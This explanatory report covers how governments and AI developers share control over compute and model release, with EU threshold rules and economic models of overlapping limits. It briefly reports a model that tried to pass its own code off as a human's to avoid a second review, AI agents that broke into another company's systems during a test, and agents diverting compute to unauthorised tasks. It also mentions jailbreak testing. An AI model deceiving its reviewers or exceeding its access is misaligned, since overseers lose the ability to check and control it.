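# Coordination between governments and AI developers over compute and deployment controls

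## Who controls computing power and model release

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and decides how to release them. Developers and governments can both limit how much computing power goes into an advanced model and who uses it afterwards. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A deployment control is any limit on when a developer releases a model, who may use it or what they may use it for.

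Developers initiate most of these limits. Governments intervene at certain points, by request or by order, and the US government did both in the summer of 2026. When two parties can limit the same model, it must be clear which party acts on which control, whether their actions offset each other or conflict, who is responsible for the result, and which arrangements between them could work. Actions offset each other when one cancels some or all of the other's effect. They conflict when the parties want different outcomes, or when one party can comply only by giving up its own limit.

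### How to measure computing power

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts through repeated arithmetic on training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

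training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights used to process each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. With one trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the result is about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the year's main international scientific review of AI on the law blog Inside Privacy.

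A developer can do the same amount of computation with many chips in a short time or with fewer chips over a longer time. If each chip can perform 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second and runs at 40% of that speed during training, 100,000 chips would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, and half as many would take about 58. A government that restricts a developer's supply of chips therefore slows a run of a given size, but it limits the size only if the developer's time is also limited.

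A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule or company policy applies. A capability threshold is based instead on a level of tested ability, such as skill at hacking. Developers can estimate compute before a training run begins, but they can't test ability until they have a model to test. Compute is an imperfect measure of ability, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power while it produces an answer. A limit on training compute does not cover the computing power used to produce answers.

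### The companies and public bodies

Chip makers design and sell the processors, and Nvidia is the largest of them in AI. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own data centres, rent out computing time and often sell access to finished models. The most important developers here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some companies have several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, rents them out and trains its own models.

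In the United States, the Commerce Department administers export controls on chips and other commercial technology. It also houses CAISI, which tests AI models and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of power, water and similar systems defend theirs. The National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the Commerce Secretary also invited him to help manage CAISI.

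The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models. Its yearly budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### One model from chips to withdrawal

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model under two names. Three days later, the company had to switch both off.

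Before training starts, a developer decides how many chips to buy or rent, and from whom. The US government's main power at this stage is export control. The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips may leave the country and where they may go. A US developer that trains at home needs no export licence for the chips it uses there.

During training, the developer chooses the data, the size of the run and when to pause or stop. Anthropic trained this model on public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model. Staff tested saved copies during training. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).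 No US federal body licenses training runs. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence to develop or release one.

Next, the developer uses the model internally, which can go on for some time before the public hears of it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before launch, and Anthropic documented one case in which the model tried to pass its own code off as a human's to avoid a second review. Because some of the risk arises before customers have access, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) places monitoring and containment at every stage of training. The developer decides which employees and automated agents may use the model and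 how closely to watch them. It also has to stop thieves from copying the weights. According to its *Safety overview*, OpenAI added stricter isolation for GPT-6 Astra and encrypted the copies of the model it saved during training.

A government can examine a model before release if the developer allows it. Testing at this stage by a government body or another outsider is called pre-release testing. CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and said that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure the model's underlying capabilities. At Anthropic, outside results inform the decision, but an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final judgement on how a model changes the company's assessment of risk.

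In a limited release, a developer gives a powerful model to a few trusted partner organisations before everyone else, usually for defensive work. Mythos 5 went to cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic runs in collaboration with the US government. The developer picks the partners and sets the terms of their access. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can voluntarily choose partners together with the government and give the government up to 30 days' access beforehand.

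The version released to everyone, Fable 5, has the same weights but different safeguards, which are technical measures that stop a released model from helping with harmful tasks. Its main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When one detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the classifiers also caught harmless requests.

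A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak does this across a wide range of forbidden tasks. Anthropic reported that outside testers it paid to look for universal jailbreaks found none in more than 1,000 hours, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and no US agency had to approve the launch.

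A developer or cloud provider can cut off access to a model that runs on its servers, but a developer cannot recall weights that it has published for anyone to download. Anthropic had kept the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when, on 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the only way to be sure of complying was to disable both models for every customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the target as a frontier model "showing advanced cyber capabilities", while Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak that it considered narrow and minor. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced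 AI models* that the restrictions ended on 30 June.

Set against the actors, the controls look like this:

| Control | Developer | Chip makers and cloud providers | US government | EU AI Office and UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of chips | Buys or rents | Sell or rent out | Licenses exports | No direct role |
| Training | Sets size, data and pauses | Provide capacity | No federal licence | EU can demand documents |
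| Internal use | Sets access and monitoring | May host the model | CAISI tests by agreement | UK tests by agreement |
| Limited release | Chooses partners and terms | May host the model | Can help choose partners, by agreement | UK tests by agreement |
| General release | Sets date and safeguards | May sell access | CAISI tests by agreement; no federal licence | EU enforces the AI Act; UK tests by agreement |
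| Withdrawal | Cuts off access, if it kept the weights | Can cut off access they host | Can bar foreign nationals through export control | EU can require restriction or recall |

### Four kinds of government power

Most US activity on frontier models rests on voluntary agreements, including CAISI's testing arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Accord, a safety pact that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to check whether their safety controls work as stated, according to a White House announcement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, but no regulation backs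 that deadline. Under a voluntary arrangement, a major developer can also decline to take part, a weakness that the Congressional Research Service raised about Executive Order 14409.

A government request can put more pressure on a company than its legal form suggests. Sobhan also reported that OpenAI was asked to confine its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its newest product for 18 days may not feel free to refuse. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this pressure explains any developer's cooperation.

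A statute can compel much more, because a legislature can require disclosure, testing or a licence and attach penalties. Under the EU's AI Act, the main example, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, require the developer to restrict or recall it, and impose fines. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed compulsory evaluation of some models before release, but as of July 2026 the federal approach was still largely voluntary. Existing federal statutes do cover people who use AI to break into computers, and the June order directed the Attorney General to prioritise those prosecutions. CISA's binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies, not developers.

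Export control lets the US government forbid transferring a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and the order to Anthropic took the same approach. The power works quickly, and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day it received the order, which arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon. It is also blunt, because a developer that cannot sort its users by nationality has to shut out everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, called the order an escalation and advised companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Anthropic complied, but argued that a power to block unsafe releases should come from a statute with a transparent process. It also said the government's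 letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

A government can write conditions into its contracts and buy from another company if a developer refuses them, but this binds only companies that want the sale. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 set such conditions for national security agencies, which must make sure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption* reports that the Commerce Department is turning its National AI Center in San Francisco into a gateway between federal agencies and AI companies. In the same article, the government's chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, complained of year-long procurement, which is slow for a product that developers replace every few months. Government buyers may also want looser limits. The June memorandum told agencies to work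 with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, some of whom may want abilities that a developer's safeguards block.

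## What happens when two parties limit the same thing

When a government and a developer both limit the same AI model, the second limit can add protection, change nothing or leave the public less safe, depending on how the two combine. They may be two ceilings on the same quantity, two efforts that add up, two checks in a row, two vetoes, or two efforts that pull in opposite directions. Economists worked out many of these cases for charity, pollution and property, and since 2025 researchers have built similar economic models of AI regulation.

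### Two ceilings on one quantity

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with W FLOP, its own policy allows at most D, and the law allows at most G. If the developer respects both ceilings, then:

training compute = min(W, D, G)

If a developer wants to exceed the lower ceiling, that ceiling is the binding limit, the one that determines the outcome. Suppose the developer wants a run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP, but its own policy caps runs at 3 × 10^26 and the law caps them at 5 × 10^26. The run will be 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Tightening the legal ceiling to 4 × 10^26 or abolishing it would not change the size of the run, because a legal ceiling has an effect only if it is below 3 × 10^26.

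This assumes that the developer keeps its own ceiling, but a company can usually drop its own policy. Suppose there is a 20% chance that competition leads the developer to do so. Without a law, the expected size of the run is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.0, in units of 10^26 FLOP. With a legal ceiling of 5, it is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4. A legal ceiling can therefore be worth having as a backstop even if it changes nothing today.

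The formula also requires both ceilings to apply to the same quantity. A government that restricts chips and a developer that restricts training time are limiting different factors. If the government halves the number of chips and the developer refuses to train for longer, the size of the run also halves. Tightening either limit then shrinks the run further.

Companies can sometimes choose their regulator, and then the looser ceiling binds. If one agency allows 2 × 10^26 FLOP and another allows 5 × 10^26, a developer subject to both must stop at the lower limit, but a developer that can choose its agency will go up to the higher one. Camacho and Glicksman (2019) discuss this problem among US bank regulators in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*. They argue that Congress overlooked an option that might have worked better than closer coordination, which was to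 increase overlap so that no bank could choose to answer only to the weakest regulator.

When the law sets a minimum standard, the higher of the legal minimum and the developer's own level should apply, so a minimum below the developer's own level should have no effect. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds this in a model where one AI company sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. A minimum safety standard for the firms' products doesn't change anyone's investment if the firms already meet it.

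In a similar model, regulating only one party can make the product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes an upstream developer that invests in safety first and a downstream firm that then adds to it. The two share the revenue. In one example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation, but a legal floor of 0.49 on the downstream firm alone lowers it to 0.49.

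In a simple example, the firms split the revenue equally. Revenue equals the final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of what it adds. Without a floor, each firm adds 0.25 and earns 0.1875 after costs. With the floor at 0.49, the upstream developer can choose to add nothing, because the downstream firm must then reach the floor by itself or leave the market. The downstream firm still makes about 0.005, so it stays, and the upstream developer's earnings rise to 0.245.

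With quadratic costs like these, Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one floor will backfire whenever both firms get part of the revenue. They also find that setting floors for both firms can remedy this. Floors of 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream double final safety to 1, and each firm earns 0.25 if they split revenue equally. Each firm wanted the other to invest more but couldn't rely on the other's promise to do so, and the law makes that promise enforceable.

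Tsoy does not find the backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks. Both results are theoretical, so it is unclear which better describes real AI companies. The question matters most for rules that apply only to the companies that deploy a model, since those rules let its original developer leave the work to someone else.

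### Efforts that add up

Much safety work has no natural ceiling. A government and a developer can both look for jailbreaks or watch for misuse, and more work by either reduces the risk. Let g be the government's effort and d the developer's. The developer chooses d to minimise its expected loss plus the cost of its own work:

L·exp(−(g + d)) + c·d

Here L is the loss the developer would expect if nobody did any safety work, and c is the cost of one unit of effort. The exponential means that each extra unit removes the same share, about 63%, of the loss that remains. At the margin, more effort saves L·exp(−(g + d)) per unit and costs c. The developer stops when these are equal, which gives:

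g + d = ln(L/c), so d = max(0, ln(L/c) − g)

With L = 100 and c = 10, the total is ln 10, or about 2.3.

| Government effort | Developer effort | Total effort | Developer's expected loss | Developer's spending on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 10 | 23 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 5 | 0 |

Each unit of government work displaces one unit of the developer's until the developer's effort reaches zero. Economists call this crowding out. The developer saves 10 for every unit the government supplies, so the public in effect subsidizes the developer and gets no extra safety.

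The developer's L counts only the developer's own losses. If the loss to everyone is ten times as large, the best total effort is ln(1000/10), or about 4.6. A government that tries to reach this level through its own work must supply all 4.6 units, because the developer stops contributing once the total reaches about 2.3. Changing the developer's incentives may be cheaper. If a fine doubles L to 200, or a subsidy halves c to 5, the developer chooses a total of ln 20, or about 3.0. Tsoy likewise finds that fines for accidents and well-placed subsidies raise total safety investment, although fines cut profits and may slow adoption. Legal liability can change the developer's incentives in the same way.

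The classic version of the displacement argument concerns public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, showed that a small transfer of wealth between voluntary contributors leaves the total contribution unchanged, because the person who gains gives more and the person who loses gives less. Larger transfers can change who contributes, and then the total changes. Taxes can also leave the total unchanged. If the government takes $10 from a donor and gives it to a cause the donor already supports, the donor can give $10 less. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) conclude that government provision has no effect until private giving stops altogether. Even a subsidy for donors changes nothing in that model, because the donors pay for it through their taxes.

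Companies can displace each other's work in this way too. In Tsoy's model, a firm that uses another company's language model adds k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ) units of safety data, where k_m is the effective total the firm wants and n is the number of units the model's provider has already used. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps less with the firm's particular product. If k_m = 100, ρ = 0.5 and the provider uses 2,500 units, they count as 50 and the firm adds 50. If the provider uses 3,600, they count as 60 and the firm adds 40. The effective total exceeds 100 only if the provider uses more than 10,000 units, in which case the firm adds none.

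Market prices can partly offset a limit even when no party means to relax its own. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that give computing power to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks their owners never authorised. Owners can pay for verification to reduce this diversion. But when all firms verify more, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and cancels part of the gain. Pinter finds that firms can still make people better off overall if they all shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification.

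A rule that requires a developer to do more safety work may also displace some of its other work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts with a lab that uses 50% of its compute for research into stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Suppose a regulator wants safety to get 15%. Taking the extra 10 points from customers would not change the pace of research into stronger models, but taking them from that research would slow it by about 11%, since Gan assumes that its pace varies with the square root of its compute. The slowdown would give safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of ability, but would also prolong exposure to the risks at each level.

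In Gan's main scenario, a well-timed shift of compute from customers to safety cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Allowing cuts to research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point. These probabilities follow from assumed levels of risk, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the figures. That comparison also depends on how much of the research compute could be used to serve customers once the research is finished.

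Government effort displaces developer effort one for one only if the two are interchangeable. A government may have something the developer lacks, such as secret intelligence about attackers, that makes the developer's own work more effective. Suppose the expected loss is L·exp(−(1 + g)·d), where d is the developer's work and g is the government's help. With no help, the developer again does 2.3 units of work. With g = 1 it does only 1.5, but each unit counts double, so total protection rises to 3.0. A government that wants to add safety should therefore look first for work that the developer can't do.

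### What experiments show about displacement

Researchers find less crowding out in the laboratory than the simplest theory predicts. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni tested whether government contributions funded by a fixed tax would completely replace voluntary ones, and found that they did not. Subjects who paid the tax were significantly more cooperative, even though the theory predicted the same total with or without it. Andreoni took this as evidence that people get some private benefit from the act of giving, which economists call a warm glow. A developer may get a similar commercial benefit from its own safety work, since customers and staff can value the company's reputation for safety, which government work doesn't supply.

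*Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung, 2024) treats charitable causes as different products rather than one interchangeable good, and shows that government contributions can then increase private giving.

A promise to step in can instead discourage voluntary contributions. In *Crowding Out in Public Goods with a Provision Point Technology*, Hall ran an experiment in which a group had to raise a minimum amount to get a public good. In some sessions, a group that fell short got its money back but not the good. In others, the government provided the good anyway and paid for it with taxes. This backstop reduced voluntary contributions, on top of the other kinds of crowding out that economists had already studied.

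None of these experiments involved AI developers, and people who contribute small sums may behave differently from companies with large budgets. Still, partial displacement seems a better starting assumption than no displacement or full displacement. The displacement is likely to be larger when developers expect the government to catch whatever they miss.

### Two checks in a row

Suppose a developer's own tests miss 10% of dangerous models, and a government's tests miss 20%. If the misses are independent, a dangerous model has a 2% chance of getting past both (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). But if the government's tests miss every dangerous model that the developer's tests miss, the chance is 10%, the same as with the developer's tests alone.

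Most real pairs of tests probably lie somewhere between these cases. For miss rates m₁ and m₂ with correlation r, the combined rate is:

m₁·m₂ + r·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

With these numbers, that comes to 0.02 + 0.12r. A correlation of one third triples the combined rate to 0.06, and a correlation of two thirds raises it to 0.1, the worst possible result for this pair. Correlation is likely to be high when both parties use the same test questions or when the government relies on information from the developer. Using different methods and staff should reduce it. UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 suggests that a second team sometimes finds what others missed.

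The developer may also check less carefully because the government is checking too. If the developer's miss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.6 while the government's stays at 0.2, the combined rate is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, even if their misses are independent. This is worse than the 0.1 the developer achieved alone, as it would be for any developer miss rate above 0.5.

In the effort model, a developer would go past that point only if it overrated the government's test. Suppose a check's miss rate is exp(−effort). Working alone, the developer chose 2.3 units of effort, which gives a miss rate of 0.1. The government's miss rate of 0.2 corresponds to 1.6 units, so the developer cuts its own effort to 0.7 units. Its own miss rate is then 0.5, and the combined rate is back to 0.1. To let its own miss rate rise to 0.6, the developer would have to overrate the government's test slightly, believing that it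 misses about 17% of dangerous models rather than 20%. So when a government tests a developer's models, it should tell the developer how much its tests are likely to miss.

### Two vetoes

Checks also block models that are safe. If the developer and the government each raise a false alarm on 10% of safe models, and either can stop a release, the share of safe models they block is:

1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19

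With three such vetoes the share is 27%, and with five it is 41%. If both parties raise false alarms on the same models, the share stays at 10%. Overlap between the checks therefore helps here, but it does harm when the aim is to catch dangerous models.

Whether a second veto is worth having depends on how many models are dangerous. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, the developer's check misses 10% of them, the government's check misses 20%, and the two checks are independent.

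| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The developer decides alone | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Either party can block | 0.2 | 17.1 |
| Only both together can block | 2.8 | 0.9 |

Compared with leaving the decision to the developer alone, giving the government a veto prevents 0.8 dangerous releases and blocks 8.1 more safe ones. The veto is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about ten times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, that threshold rises to about 110 times. A government can keep the threshold low by limiting its veto to models with worrying abilities.

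When each veto holder can set its own conditions, the combined burden on users is greater than if one party held the only veto. Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, imagine a car park where drivers need a green permit from one person and a red permit from another. Suppose nobody will park at a total price of $12, and each dollar off attracts one more car. A single owner would charge $6, get six cars and earn $36. Two permit issuers would each charge $4, for a total price of $8, and would get four cars and earn $32 between them. Drivers pay more and the issuers earn less because each issuer sets its price without counting the income the other loses as a result. With n issuers, the number of cars is 1/(n + 1) of what it would be if parking were free. Economists call this underuse the tragedy of the anticommons.

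For a new AI model, a party might require a month of delay or an extra condition on access instead of charging a price. Buchanan and Yoon apply the idea to government permits, including those for a planned resort in Sardinia that needed approval from several regional agencies. They acknowledge that it fits permits imperfectly, since officials may not want to collect anything and may be allowed to refuse only for a good reason. They also accept that overlapping authorities have stopped some projects that would have done harm.

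US federal agencies often have overlapping tasks. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, fifteen have a role in food safety and twelve deal with exports. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) argues that merging such agencies would not solve their problems, and instead describes ways to manage the overlap, such as duties to interact, formal agreements between agencies and joint policymaking. These tools are closer to what is available to a government and a private developer, since the two can't merge. They may work less well in that case, however, because federal agencies are at least part of one government, while a developer also has owners and customers to satisfy.

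### Opposed aims

Sometimes one party wants a safeguard and the other wants it gone. Both can spend money on lawyers, lobbying or technical workarounds, and each side's spending reduces the effect of the other's. In a simple model of such a contest, the developer's chance of getting its way equals its share of the total spending:

p = d/(d + g)

Here d and g are the amounts of money the developer and the government spend. If winning is worth V to the developer, it chooses d to maximise V·d/(d + g) − d, which gives V·g/(d + g)² = 1. If winning is worth the same to the government, both spend V/4.

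When winning is worth V = 100 to each side, each spends 25 and has a 50% chance. If the stakes double for both, each spends 50, which raises their combined spending by 50 but leaves each with a 50% chance. Unequal stakes do change the odds. If a government values winning at 300 and a developer values it at 100, the government spends about 56, the developer spends about 19, and the government wins 75% of the time. Doubling both stakes would again double the spending without changing the odds.

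The parties could save this money by agreeing on a compromise in advance. Buchanan and Yoon warn that such bargains may fail when the people who can block a project have motives other than money, because they may not care about compensation. This applies both to a developer that sees a safeguard as a matter of principle and to an official who sees removing it as a matter of national security.

The model also fails when one side can give the other an order. Anthropic disputed the US government's reasons for restricting Fable 5 in June 2026 but disabled it the same day. The government's legal power decided the immediate result, and spending could affect only what happened afterwards.

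### Threats, repeated dealings and unequal information

The effort model treats the government's action as fixed before the developer responds, but a developer may do more safety work to prevent a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that restrain themselves just enough that the public does not find political action worthwhile.

In the effort model, the developer does 2.3 units of safety work on its own, at a total cost of 33 including its expected loss, and the public's expected loss is 100. A statute could require 4.6 units and cut the public's loss to 10. If passing it takes political effort equivalent to a loss of 40 for the public, the statute will pass, because the gain of 90 is larger. But if the developer first raises its effort to 3.0, the public's loss falls to 50. The statute would then gain the public only 40 more, which is no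 longer enough to justify passing it. The developer's total cost is 35, compared with 47 under the statute. The threat of a statute has increased the developer's effort, whereas direct government work would have displaced it. If passing the statute took effort equivalent to a loss of 100, the threat would not be credible and the developer would stay at 2.3.

Companies' releases of toxic chemicals provide some evidence for this. Maxwell and colleagues found that these releases fell when the threat of regulation grew. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, which is a rough stand-in because the same groups could also pressure firms directly.

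Voluntary action can also prevent laws that would have served the public better. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest environmental programmes by companies made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The experiments covered only environmental programmes, but a safety pact among all the leading AI developers could also reduce pressure for stricter rules, even if the pact were weak.

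A developer risks stricter rules when it shows how much it can regulate itself. Lyon and Maxwell (2016) point out in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that if self-regulation fails to prevent a law, regulators may demand more from the firms that regulated themselves the most. A firm that expects this may hide how cheaply it could improve.

Regulators also have incentives. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses a game in which users, developers and regulators respond to what they stand to gain. Regulators may get more money as people use more AI, for example through a tax on sales of AI products. A regulator funded this way has reason to care about public trust in AI, but also to welcome growth.

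Repeated dealings can discourage a developer from relaxing. Suppose again that the government supplies 1.6 units of effort. Including the loss the developer still expects, a model costs it 25 if it keeps its own effort at 2.3 and 17 if it relaxes, so relaxing once saves 8. But if the government responds with the statute, the next model costs 47, which is 22 more than if the developer had kept up its effort. A developer that plans to release several models may therefore do better by keeping up its effort, even though relaxing would cost less for a single model.

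This works only if the government can tell that the developer has relaxed. A developer knows how many staff and how much computing time it gave to safety tests, while an outsider may see only the finished model and a report. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors to a public good have private information of this kind, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. So a government that can't observe a developer's effort can't assume any particular rate of crowding out. Developers can lack information too. According to Anthropic, the June 2026 order gave no specific details of the government's concern, so the company had to guess what additional safety work would have addressed it.

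## Compute thresholds in law and in company policy

Governments often can't observe how much work a developer puts into safety, but training compute is a single number that a developer can estimate and report. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York use it to decide which developers have extra duties. The largest developers' own policies once used growth in compute to decide when to test a model, but now rely mainly on what the model can do. As a result, a model can trigger legal duties without reaching any of its developer's own thresholds, or the reverse.

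### How to count training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate training compute. One is the rule of thumb 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights.

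Take a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, with 150 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 10% below 10^25 FLOP, the EU's main compute threshold.

The other way is to calculate from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. The Commission counts every operation equally, however precise the numbers are. A developer that trains with less precise numbers may finish sooner, but its count stays the same.

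Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. For an estimate of 9.0 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. A developer could therefore honestly report a number below the threshold for a model that is above it.

Training after the main run can also push a model above a compute threshold. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Suppose the model in the example generates one trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on all of them. Generating the tokens takes two operations per weight for each token, or 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on them takes six, or 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The total rises to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold.

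The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of data. It also includes generating synthetic data, meaning training material that a model produces, unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that only score the main model's answers.

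Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller student model on the outputs of a larger teacher model, is harder to capture. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a student with 20 billion weights trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens come from a teacher with 400 billion weights, and generating them takes another 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold, even if training the teacher took 5 × 10^25. The student may still acquire much of the teacher's skill at the tasks in its training data.

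The count also leaves out the computing power a model uses to produce answers. A user can have the same model attempt a problem 50 times and keep the best answer, which may be much better than the answer from a single attempt.

### The EU's two thresholds

The Commission uses a low compute threshold to identify general-purpose models. A model normally qualifies if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to qualify, even at 10^24 FLOP. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of the documentation duties do not apply to free and open-source models.

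The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act treats such a model as posing systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Open-source models are not exempt at this level. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German trade magazine, cites an estimate by Austria's regulator RTR that Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

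A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their total compute before the main training run starts, so the notification may be due long before there is a model to test. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, including any used for further training after release.

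With its notification, the developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, and its extra duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards as grounds for exemption, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk. The Commission compares the model with other models at the time, so a model of a given size can qualify for exemption more easily as the leading models improve. A developer that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP may have a good case now that the largest runs use perhaps ten times as much.

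The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but must give new reasons.

The Commission normally treats a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP on RTR's estimate. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the applicable limit when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

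The one-third rule can give odd results near the threshold. Suppose a model took 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and further training adds 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the original developer did the extra training, it must notify the Commission. If another company did it independently, that company would normally not count as the provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and expects more to do so as companies use more compute on them.

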